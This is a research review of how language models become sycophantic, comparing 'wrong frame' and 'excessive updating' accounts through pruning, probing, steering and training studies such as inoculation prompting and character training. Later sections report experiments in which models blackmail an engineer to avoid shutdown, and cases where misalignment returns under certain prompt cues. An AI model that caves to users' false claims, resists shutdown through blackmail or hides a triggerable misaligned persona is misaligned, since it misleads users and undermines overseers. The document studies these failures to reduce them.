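Changing a pronoun can change the tone of a prompt. "I believe the answer is B" may call for tact in a way that a report of a stranger's belief doesn't. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, found a similar pattern when they asked three chatbots about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who had become cold. The replies built on the narrator's interpretation in 36 percent of first-person cases and 19 percent of third-person ones. But replies to third-person accounts more often offered a different interpretation with equal confidence, so switching to the third person didn't simply make the models neutral. The study was small, with 72 replies and one coder.

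The wording can also change the apparent evidence. A model that follows "an expert said" more than "I think" may be weighing testimony from a single perspective rather than switching frames. The wording also changes which continuations are likely. In ordinary text, "What do we think the answer is?" is usually followed by the answer "we" have just given, and a model trained to predict text could learn this pattern without a separate mechanism for selecting beliefs.

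*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports the same difficulty in using language models to simulate survey respondents. Rewording questions in the third person brought the simulated answers closer to real respondents' answers on most items. The paper offers three explanations: the model may have been less likely to answer as though someone were evaluating it, it may have stopped adjusting its answers to agree with the user, or it may have switched from answering as one person to predicting how a population would answer. The data didn't favour any of these explanations.

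Better controls could rule out some of these alternatives. For example, researchers could keep the tone and evidence constant by stating the same opinion in the same words, then ask some models for the fact and others for the user's belief. If a new wording made the model better at reporting the fact without making it worse at reporting the belief, it would be unlikely that the model had improved just by ignoring the opinion. This would still only show that the model had answered the right question. Researchers would need to look inside the model to find out whether it used anything like a router.

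## Tests of whether sycophancy is a wrong choice of frame

A model may agree with a user that water is an element, even though it would have answered correctly without the user's opinion. It might still represent water as a compound and have mistakenly answered with the user's belief, which would make frame-level interventions attractive. Or it might have taken the user's remark as evidence and changed its answer about water itself, in which case there may be no correct answer left under the reality frame.

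Suppose that without an opinion from the user, the model favours "compound" by odds of 20 to 1. On the wrong-frame explanation, the model still has those odds after the user speaks, but it reads its answer from somewhere else. On the updating explanation, the remark changes the odds. For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before ÷ strength of the evidence

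The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the user would be to call water an element if it were one than if it weren't. A user who is right two thirds of the time on such yes-or-no questions provides evidence of strength 2, so the odds should fall to 10 to 1, still in favour of "compound". A model that treats the remark as evidence of strength 40 favours "element" by 2 to 1. Its error is giving the remark far too much weight, not confusing the user's belief with reality. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy using this kind of Bayesian consistency, so it can test models on questions without an answer key.

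The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Wrong frame | Excessive updating |
|---|---|---|
| Change who makes the claim | The user's belief has a special influence | Influence depends on how reliable the source seems |
| Look for the correct answer inside a model that is agreeing | It is still there | It is weaker or gone |
| Disable whatever produces the sycophancy | The model still updates on good evidence | It updates less on good evidence too |

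These predictions are less decisive than they look, because an expert's belief is also a frame, and a model could mistake it for reality just as it could the user's belief.

### Sources that persuade more than the user

In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues argued for the updating explanation and tested it on two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied who endorsed it. To make the wrong answer tempting, they used the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible.

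Experts, textbooks and agreement between several sources moved the models much more than the user's own opinion did. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, the models followed the source more often as the figure rose. An answer from a lookup tool was particularly persuasive, and for most models it was nearly as persuasive when the user reported what the tool had returned. The apparent quality of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than who delivers it.

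Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or a stranger, which fits the earlier finding that "I believe" has more effect than "they believe". But in another experiment, a professor endorsed one wrong answer and the user endorsed a different one. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the professor more often, in many cases by a large margin.

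Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They checked that the models understood the instruction and could use it, partly with a side game in which the best move depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

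This is decent evidence that the models weren't seeking approval in the moment. It doesn't count against the wrong-frame explanation, because a model could confuse two people's beliefs even when nobody is watching. The prompts in both conditions also told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have reduced the motive to please before the comparison began. And a habit learned from users' approval might persist when the user is absent.

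The frontier models also differed in how readily they changed their answers for anyone. Opus 5 was much less likely than Sonnet 5 to follow either a user or a trustworthy source. This may simply be because Opus is more confident in its first answers, which should make it move less whoever is speaking. To address this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself under different interventions against sycophancy. They gave all the models system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and also steered two open models. The more an intervention reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce agreement with reliable sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The correlation was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

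### Removing a thousand weights

A correlation in behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism, so Shapira and colleagues disabled part of the mechanism directly. Their method estimates what would happen if a single weight in the model were set to zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. For a weight w, the estimate is

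change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 0.90. The researchers used these estimates as follows:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the user had made the model abandon a correct answer, and average the estimated change for each weight. A high average marks a weight that supports sycophantic answers.
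2. Average the size of the change, in either direction, over 512 neutral questions and ordinary instructions. A high average marks a weight that the model needs for other things.
3. Within each weight matrix, protect the weights that the model needs most.
4. Set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that most support sycophancy.

This removes about one in ten million of the eligible weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the share of answers that changed under the user's influence from 57.4 to 37.5 percent. When the user pushed back after an answer, in wording not used to choose the weights, the share fell from 84.7 to 48.6 percent. The reductions were similar on Qwen2.5 7B. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect.

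The models mostly kept their general ability. Llama's MMLU score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 percent, and Qwen's fell from 67.9 to 64.3 percent. A prompt that asked Llama to consider whether the user was right reduced sycophancy even more, to 21.8 percent in the first test, but also lowered its MMLU score to 35.9 percent.

The examples used to choose the weights contained no claims from reliable sources. Even so, the pruned models responded less to such claims, including correct ones that would have fixed a mistake. The table gives the average shift in log-odds toward the answer that the user or source asserted:

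| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer; the model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User asserts the right answer; the model was wrong | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer; the model was right | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer; the model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

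On Llama, pruning reduced a mistaken user's influence, as intended, by 35 percent, but it also reduced a reliable source's ability to correct the model by 53 percent. The results were better on Qwen, where the reductions were 42 and 25 percent. Both models could still learn from examples in the prompt that a made-up label such as "foo" stood for a kind of review or news article, so they hadn't stopped using their context altogether.

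Shapira and colleagues then chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only claims from reliable sources. Of these weights, 38.8 percent on Llama and 30.2 percent on Qwen were the same as the ones chosen for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, 84.7 and 69.9 percent were the same. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1 percent. The overlap between the reliable-source and sycophancy selections is therefore a bit under half of what one would expect if they reflected the same behaviour. That is a large overlap, but an intervention may still be able to separate the two better.

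This is good evidence that reducing sycophancy can reduce warranted updating, but weaker evidence against the wrong-frame explanation. In the template sentences, one subspace could select among several kinds of special frame, including hypotheticals and the past. If a model also uses one mechanism to read out the claims of users and professors, disabling it would weaken the influence of both. In that case, the sycophantic model would be reading from the wrong frame, but correcting this would also make it give less weight to good evidence.

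Cases where the user only expresses doubt are harder to explain as a wrong frame. A user who says "I don't think B is correct" hasn't given another answer for the model to read out, but both models still became less confident in B when B was right, as an updating model would. These cases also count somewhat against a more mundane explanation of the shared weights, that they just copy whichever option the prompt endorses. Copying can't be ruled out for the other cases, since every question was multiple choice.

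### Whether the correct answer survives

If sycophancy is a wrong choice of frame, researchers should be able to find the correct answer inside the model while it agrees with a mistaken user. Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that this is roughly what happens, and calls sycophancy "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap".

Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they respond to a user's right and wrong answers to trivia questions, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user involved. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. So the models seem to detect a user's mistake with much the same components they use to detect any false statement. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy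 at judging statements hardly changed (69 to 70 percent).

The heads therefore help the model resist mistaken users. It's less clear what they do when the model gives in. Pandey's comparison averages over prompts with wrong opinions, most of which Gemma resisted, so the signal could be strong on average but weak when Gemma agreed. The updating explanation is also consistent with the effect of silencing the heads. If they check a claim against what the model has learned, without them the model would give an unsupported claim too much weight.

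A comparison of two versions of Llama 70B is more suggestive. Version 3.3, which has the same base weights as 3.1 but different later training, was sycophantic 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for 3.1. The two rankings still shared 71 percent of their top heads in 3.3, compared with 79 percent in 3.1. Removing the direction associated with the user's error raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one. The newer model apparently still detects the error in much the same way but makes better use of that detection. If so, at least some of the older model's sycophancy wasn't due to missing knowledge.

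Noël, in *Belief Without Justification* (2026), traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one direction in the input and writes another to the output with a certain strength. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the strongest part of one matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it increased sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The exception was a version of Mistral 7B, in which compliance was spread over many parts of the weights, as Noël had predicted from the weights alone.

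Noël describes sycophantic behaviour as following the user's belief instead of the model's own representation of the world. The intervention doesn't establish this, because weakening a component that gives users' claims too much weight would have the same effect on the sycophancy rate. The wrong-frame explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect on neutral inputs, where the user hasn't stated an opinion for the model to read by mistake.

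A companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël), reports that strong interventions on the same layer affect the model's abilities nonlinearly. On one small Gemma 4 model, though, a suitable intervention reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest testing next whether such a model still accepts corrections from a good source.

### Agreeing with something true and agreeing with something false

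Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared two kinds of agreement that look the same because the model repeats the user's answer in both. They called it genuine agreement when the user's answer was correct (18 − 12 is 6) and sycophantic agreement when it was wrong (18 − 12 is 5). They used only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The model seems to represent first that it is agreeing, and only later whether it is agreeing with something true. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement increased sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed genuine agreement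 and praise by at most 1.0 point on average. The same method worked on two smaller models.

The model's activations distinguish repeating "5" from repeating a correct answer, as the wrong-frame explanation requires, but this may not hold for sycophancy the model produces itself. Without steering, Qwen almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so most of the sycophantic examples must have been supplied to it. A model may represent a false answer it reads under its own name differently from one a user has persuaded it to give.

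The clean separation also doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues. A model that already had the right answer doesn't need to change it to agree that 18 − 12 is 6. The difficult case for an intervention is when the model is wrong, the user or a source is right, and the model can't recognise the correct answer in advance. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments exclude such questions by design.

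Another test used harder questions from TruthfulQA, without requiring the model to know the answer. Before steering, Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers. Steering toward sycophantic agreement still changed its target 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, but the separation was weaker than on the simple questions. This result may be closer to what developers could expect in practice, where nobody filters out hard questions.

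### The same question with and without a belief

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, designed their experiment around the definition of sycophancy as a change caused by the user's opinion. They took multiple-choice questions in which a user states a belief, and wrote a matching version of each with the belief removed. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that fits the belief:

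belief push = (preference with the belief) − (preference without it)

The preference is the logit of the answer that agrees with the user minus the logit of the other answer. If the preference is 2 with the belief and −1 without it, the push is 3. A push of zero means the belief made no difference, and a negative push means the model moved away from the user's answer.

Hassani and colleagues used the same matching to build steering directions. They kept the answer fixed and compared prompts with and without the user's belief, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition keeps the belief in the prompt and compares two answers. Their method comes closer to isolating the user's perspective, but the direction would also capture the evidence that the belief seems to provide, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

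They studied three mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many "expert" subnetworks. (The components that choose the experts are called routers, but they are unrelated to the routers that select frames.) In all three models, the user's belief had little effect on the model's preference until the middle and later layers, as in Wang and colleagues' earlier work.

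Hassani and colleagues compared two ways of removing the belief direction at the components that carried the effect. Constant subtraction removes the same amount every time, while conditional subtraction removes an amount proportional to how far the activation lies along the direction. If two activations lie 3 and 0 units along it, constantly subtracting 3 leaves them at 0 and −3. Conditional subtraction at normal strength moves only the first, leaving both at 0. The researchers also trained a gate that sets how much to remove.

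The results for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite, in that order, were:

| Method | Belief push removed | School mathematics score kept | MMLU score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42%, 31%, 38% | 72%, 65%, 75% | 92%, 93%, 99% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77%, 87%, 60% | 100%, 92%, 103% | 86%, 85%, 80% |
| Learned gate | 90%, 63%, 32% | 115%, 111%, 115% | 82%, 85%, 89% |

Conditional subtraction removed more of the push and hurt mathematics performance much less, but it hurt MMLU performance more. MMLU questions contain no user opinion, so an edit that acted only on the user's belief should not have changed those scores. The direction must overlap with something the models use to answer ordinary questions. Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 8 to 29 percent.

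Hassani and colleagues' evaluation includes no users who give good reasons for their beliefs, so it can't distinguish a model that has stopped deferring to users from one that now ignores their reasons. It also tests only the choice between two answers, so it doesn't show what would happen in a longer reply.

### Facts, opinions and praise

The two explanations apply most naturally to questions of fact. When a user asks a model to endorse a political opinion, there may be no correct answer to recover. A change of frame could at most restore the position of the model's default character, which is often neutral.

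Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether models represent these cases differently. In their factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim and the user pushes back. In their opinion conversations, the model takes a neutral position and the user again pushes back. The researchers trained a probe to detect when a model gives in on one kind of question, then tested it on the other. The AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

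| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of sycophancy look similar in Gemma and fairly distinct in Llama. The steering vectors fit this pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, two separate vectors lowered the rate of giving in on opinions to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for one combined vector. The difference was smaller for facts, at 9 percent versus 11 percent.

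The similarity in Gemma may partly come from the experiment's design, since in both kinds of conversation the model drops its earlier position after similar pushback. A direction for reversing an earlier position would work on both. Pandey avoided this problem by using single-turn prompts, and found that agreement on opinions and factual sycophancy used many of the same attention heads but had nearly perpendicular directions.

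Praise seems to be separate from both. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, its direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for agreement at every layer. Shapira and colleagues' pruning effectively reduced factual sycophancy but didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their personal choices. On Qwen, average positivity in feedback rose from 42.2 to 47.9 percent.

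Categories of sycophancy aren't always separate inside a model. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found that their subspaces overlapped in three model families, and removing the subspace for one category substantially changed the others. Whether researchers find one mechanism or several probably depends on the model, the categories and the method.

Even factual sycophancy can have more than one cause. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates how strongly a model prefers the true answer, its "truth margin", from how sensitive it is to manipulation. In the water example, these are roughly the starting odds and the weight the model gives to the user's remark. Across 56 open models, instruction tuning mainly increased the truth margin. Larger models without this tuning had larger margins but were slightly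 more sensitive, while larger tuned models improved on both measures. A model can therefore become less sycophantic by knowing more, without getting better at judging how much an opinion should count. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) similarly measures how conformity depends on a model's uncertainty, instead of attributing it all to deference.

### Applying a router to a sycophantic answer

Both explanations may be right about different forms of sycophancy, though neither explains flattery very well. The wrong-frame explanation is most plausible when the model is sure of a fact and its activations represent the user's error. The updating explanation is more plausible when the model is unsure, or when its answer changes in proportion to the apparent quality of the source.

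No published study seems to test this with a learned router. Shapira and colleagues came fairly close with one of their comparison methods. They subtracted the average activation on neutral prompts from the average on prompts with a user's wrong suggestion, then steered along the resulting direction at the last token of the prompt, where Steele and colleagues found the routers. This lowered the rate at which Llama changed its answers only slightly, from 57.4 to 55.0 percent. But this kind of direction, a difference of means, did no better than a random one at switching frames in sentences about paintings, so the failure is weak evidence about what a learned router would do.

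A direct test would use questions on which the model has switched to the user's wrong answer, such as that water is an element. Researchers would train a reality router on unrelated template sentences and swap it in at the end of each question. If the model then answered "compound", even though the donor sentence was about a green hat, it must still have represented the correct answer. If it still answered "element", the user's claim might have changed what the model represents about water, or the router might not work in a conversation. To tell these apart, the researchers could check whether the same router works when the prompt reports that Anna believes water is an element and then asks for the fact.

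The test should also include questions the model initially gets wrong, each with a reliable reference note that gives the right answer. A router that restored both "compound" and the model's old mistakes would have the same problem as Shapira and colleagues' pruning.

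## Training experiments: changing which character speaks or what it says

Developers can also change a model's weights so that it needs no steering vector or special prompt. They can train the model directly on better answers, such as replies that correct mistaken users. They can also change which character or context the model associates with a behaviour, which is closer to a change of frame. The persona selection model gives a reason to expect this second kind of training to generalise well, since a change to the assistant's character should affect everything the assistant does.

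### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Training data often teach something useful and something unwanted together. **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts but leaves the replies unchanged. Developers then use the model without the request. Because the request already accounts for the behaviour, training pushes the model less towards learning it as a general habit. Preventative steering works in much the same way but uses a vector instead of a request.

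Two teams published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sycophancy. The team trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on 1,000 examples about greatest common divisors. In one example, a user thinks that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32 and asks whether this is right. The model praises the user's reasoning, works through the problem and confirms the answer. Because the user is right in every example, the model can learn to do the arithmetic, to agree with users, or both. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples made the model sycophantic.

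The inoculated version worked as follows:

1. Add an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct."
2. Fine-tune the model on the original replies.
3. Remove the instruction, give the model wrong solutions from users, and count how often it confirms them.
4. Measure its accuracy on problems where the user proposes no solution.

Most instructions that called the user's solution correct, or told the model to act as if it were, reduced sycophancy on these problems and on other tasks. Most also slightly reduced accuracy on the divisor problems. Training the model normally and then warning it at test time that the user might be wrong helped only a little, even with the best of seven warnings.

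Instructions to praise the user, by contrast, reduced how much the model praised users, but it still agreed with their wrong solutions. This fits the evidence that praise and agreement are separate inside a model. A difference between frames and traits may not explain these results. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" comes close to asking for an answer from the user's frame, but the instruction became much less effective when Wichers and colleagues changed "Behave" to "Respond", and a frame explanation gives no obvious reason for that.

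Also, neither test includes a user who proposes a correct solution. The sycophancy test uses only wrong solutions and the accuracy test has no proposed solutions, so a model that had become reluctant to confirm correct answers could still do well on both.

### Why a request can prevent learning

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple equation for how much of a trait the model shows after training:

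level after = level before + k × (level in the training data − level the request produces)

The levels before and after training are for prompts without the request. The last term is what the untrained model does when it receives the request. The constant k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the request, and k = 1 means it carries over fully.

Suppose a model's sycophancy starts at 20 on a scale of 100, the training data show a level of 90, and k is 1. These numbers are invented:

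| Level the request produces before training | Level after training, without the request |
|---|---|
| 20 (the request has no effect) | 90 |
| 70 | 40 |
| 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 |

In the second row, the request already brings the model to 70, so training adds only 20 points, which carry over to ordinary prompts. In the last row, the request produces more sycophancy than the data contain, so training makes the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

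In a toy experiment with traits such as brevity and optimism, k was consistently close to 1. The equation was less accurate for sycophancy, where the correlation between how much sycophancy an instruction produced before training and how well it worked as an inoculation was 0.57. Instructions that produced no extra sycophancy before training never worked as inoculations, but three that produced a lot of it also worked badly.

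The equation also applies to good traits, so inoculation may weaken those too. In the toy experiment, the researchers trained a model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, and inoculated it against playfulness. The model failed to learn empathy as well as playfulness, presumably because asking for playful replies already makes them more empathetic. Asking for agreement might likewise make a model more willing to agree with users who are right, and inoculation would then also reduce how much it learns this useful behaviour.

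### A request, a description or a name

In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the request in the system prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

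They also inoculated models against emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three kinds of training data, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The prompt even worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which contains nothing malicious. A prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the fault had no such effect.

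In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that depended on such an association worked as inoculations after the model had learned it, but not before. So an instruction can work without describing the behaviour if it names a character the model associates with it. Tan and colleagues explain all these results by saying that when the prompt makes a reply less surprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This explanation is compatible with frames but doesn't require them, since the prompt only has to make the reply more probable.

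The method also has practical drawbacks. Developers have to know about the fault before training and find a wording that works. In preliminary experiments on cheating at coding tasks and on toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found that longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the context

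A model that connects a behaviour with a request might show that behaviour again whenever a prompt resembles the request. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this in models trained with inoculation prompts on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The models looked aligned on standard tests but showed broad misalignment when given the inoculation prompt or harmless prompts with a similar form. Some of these harmless prompts had the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt.

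Using training replies written by the model itself and including written reasoning in the training data both reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. This matters in practice because Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

Corrections more direct than inoculation failed in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. In other experiments, coding cues could still bring out misalignment in models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations.

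Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only when the prompt contains certain cues. This is close to a frame account, but an ordinary association between certain prompts and replies would also explain the results.

Real users might supply the likely triggers for sycophancy, which is worrying. Several of the inoculation prompts for the divisor problems stated, within the user's message, that the solution was correct, and a confident user could write the same thing. When Wichers and colleagues restored the instruction to behave as if the solution were correct, the inoculated model was about as sycophantic as one trained without inoculation. This result is hard to interpret because a model following that instruction would agree with the user anyway. A better test would have users insist in their own words that they are right.

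### Writing a character into the weights

Inoculation tries to keep a behaviour out of the default character. *Open Character Training* (2025) instead gives the model a new default character, in three stages:

1. The developers write a constitution, a description of the character they want.
2. They generate pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, and train the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. This method is called direct preference optimization.
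3. They generate introspective text, in which the character reflects on itself, and fine-tune the model on it.

The paper applies this procedure to 11 personas on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all of which were already chat-trained. The second stage trains behaviour directly by teaching what the character would say in particular situations, while the third teaches the model about the character more generally. A good result therefore wouldn't show which of these two kinds of training was responsible.

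It seems to change values as well as frames, judging by Sturgeon and colleagues' probes. That may be an advantage for a developer who wants an assistant with good judgement, because the character's opinions last.

### Ethical advice, constitutions and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the largest comparison of direct and indirect training. It uses fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. These dilemmas test whether good behaviour carries over from ordinary conversations to unfamiliar situations, but they don't test sycophancy or gradual drift.

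They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
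| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the training looks very different from the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the test lowered the test scores without a corresponding improvement on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

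The datasets also differed in quality, so this result alone doesn't show that character matters more than content. Claude had revised the replies in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, misalignment was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. The drop from 15 to 3 percent also came from better replies to the same kind of dilemma. Whether the replies gave good reasons may have mattered more than which character or situation they were about.

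One training prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but was paired with a well-behaved reply. Kutasov and colleagues report that this lowered misalignment further. The inoculation equation predicts this result if the prompt would normally produce much more bad behaviour than the training data contain, because the difference is then a large negative number. The model learns to behave well despite the prompt, instead of learning that the prompt calls for bad behaviour.

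The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a small amount of general chat training. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't written to resemble the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses.

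Two details suggest that character plays a part. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as though some of its safety training applied only to Claude. And after training on the documents, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". In the terms of the cup experiments, such a model has learned values for Claude but doesn't always read them out when it speaks as itself. Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, showed the same gap.

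Changing the wording can alter a model's answers for other reasons, so these details aren't decisive. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, including why documents teach the constitution better than the same material in chat form.

### Mixed results on generalisation

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, was less encouraging. According to the note, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a brief assessment rather than an experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models.

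OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for midtraining on documents about aligned and misaligned AIs. Midtraining comes after a model has learned from general text and before the training that makes it a useful assistant. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs. The disagreement with Anthropic's results could come from the differences in documents, models or later training.

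Documents had a more lasting effect in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on texts discussing a written specification of their intended behaviour, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification their texts discussed. This would be expected if the documents teach a model how to interpret later examples of good behaviour. Because the examples were the same, the result is better evidence for the importance of character than a comparison between two different sets of examples.

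Training against a particular fault can generalise too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten faults, including sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks while largely preserving general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So training on a measured fault needn't produce the narrow improvement that Anthropic saw with similar dilemmas. However, the agents were free to choose their methods, and one that improved a sycophancy score could still have worked by changing the character.

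### The same answer with and without an opinion

Consistency training follows almost directly from the definition of sycophancy. The model first answers a question that contains no user opinion, then learns to give the same answer when the user states one. In the water example, its reply to "Is water an element?" becomes the target for "I think water is an element; is it?" Nobody has to write a correct answer, and the targets stay up to date because the model generates them itself. Christian and Mazor's models made this comparison by consulting a fresh copy of themselves, whereas consistency training builds it into the weights.

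*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions of the method, one that trains the model's outputs to match across the two prompts and one that trains its internal activations to match. The researchers had expected matching activations to work better, but matching outputs gave better protection against jailbreaks. The advantage of matching activations was that it barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

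Consistency training preserves correct agreement, as in the iron example, but it can fail the test of warranted updating. If the model's first answer is wrong and the user gives a good reason to change it, a simple version of the method would train the model to ignore that reason.

Developers could reduce the problem by training the model to give the answer it would give if it saw the user's evidence but not the user's opinion. Separating evidence from opinion is easy in a constructed dataset but much harder in real conversations.

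### Separating a change of frame from other changes

Better generalisation fits a frame explanation, but fine-tuning can change many weights at once, so other explanations also fit. The model might have learned better reasons, become more confident in its facts, or become less responsive to anything in the prompt. The training sets in these studies also usually differ in several ways. A fairer comparison would use two training sets with the same questions, corrections and amount of text, one attributing the corrections to the assistant's character and the other giving no account of who makes them or why.

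As with prompts, it would help to ask the model for both the fact and the user's belief, because a model that had only learned to ignore opinions might no longer be able to report the belief. Training the model to match activations could cause this, since a perfect match would remove all information about the opinion from the activations on the part of the prompt that the training covers.

A study of inoculation or consistency training would be more informative still if it looked inside the model for the value slot and the routers before and after training. If a frame explanation is right, the slot should still hold both the user's answer and the correct one after training, but the router for reality should determine the answer on questions where the user's belief used to.
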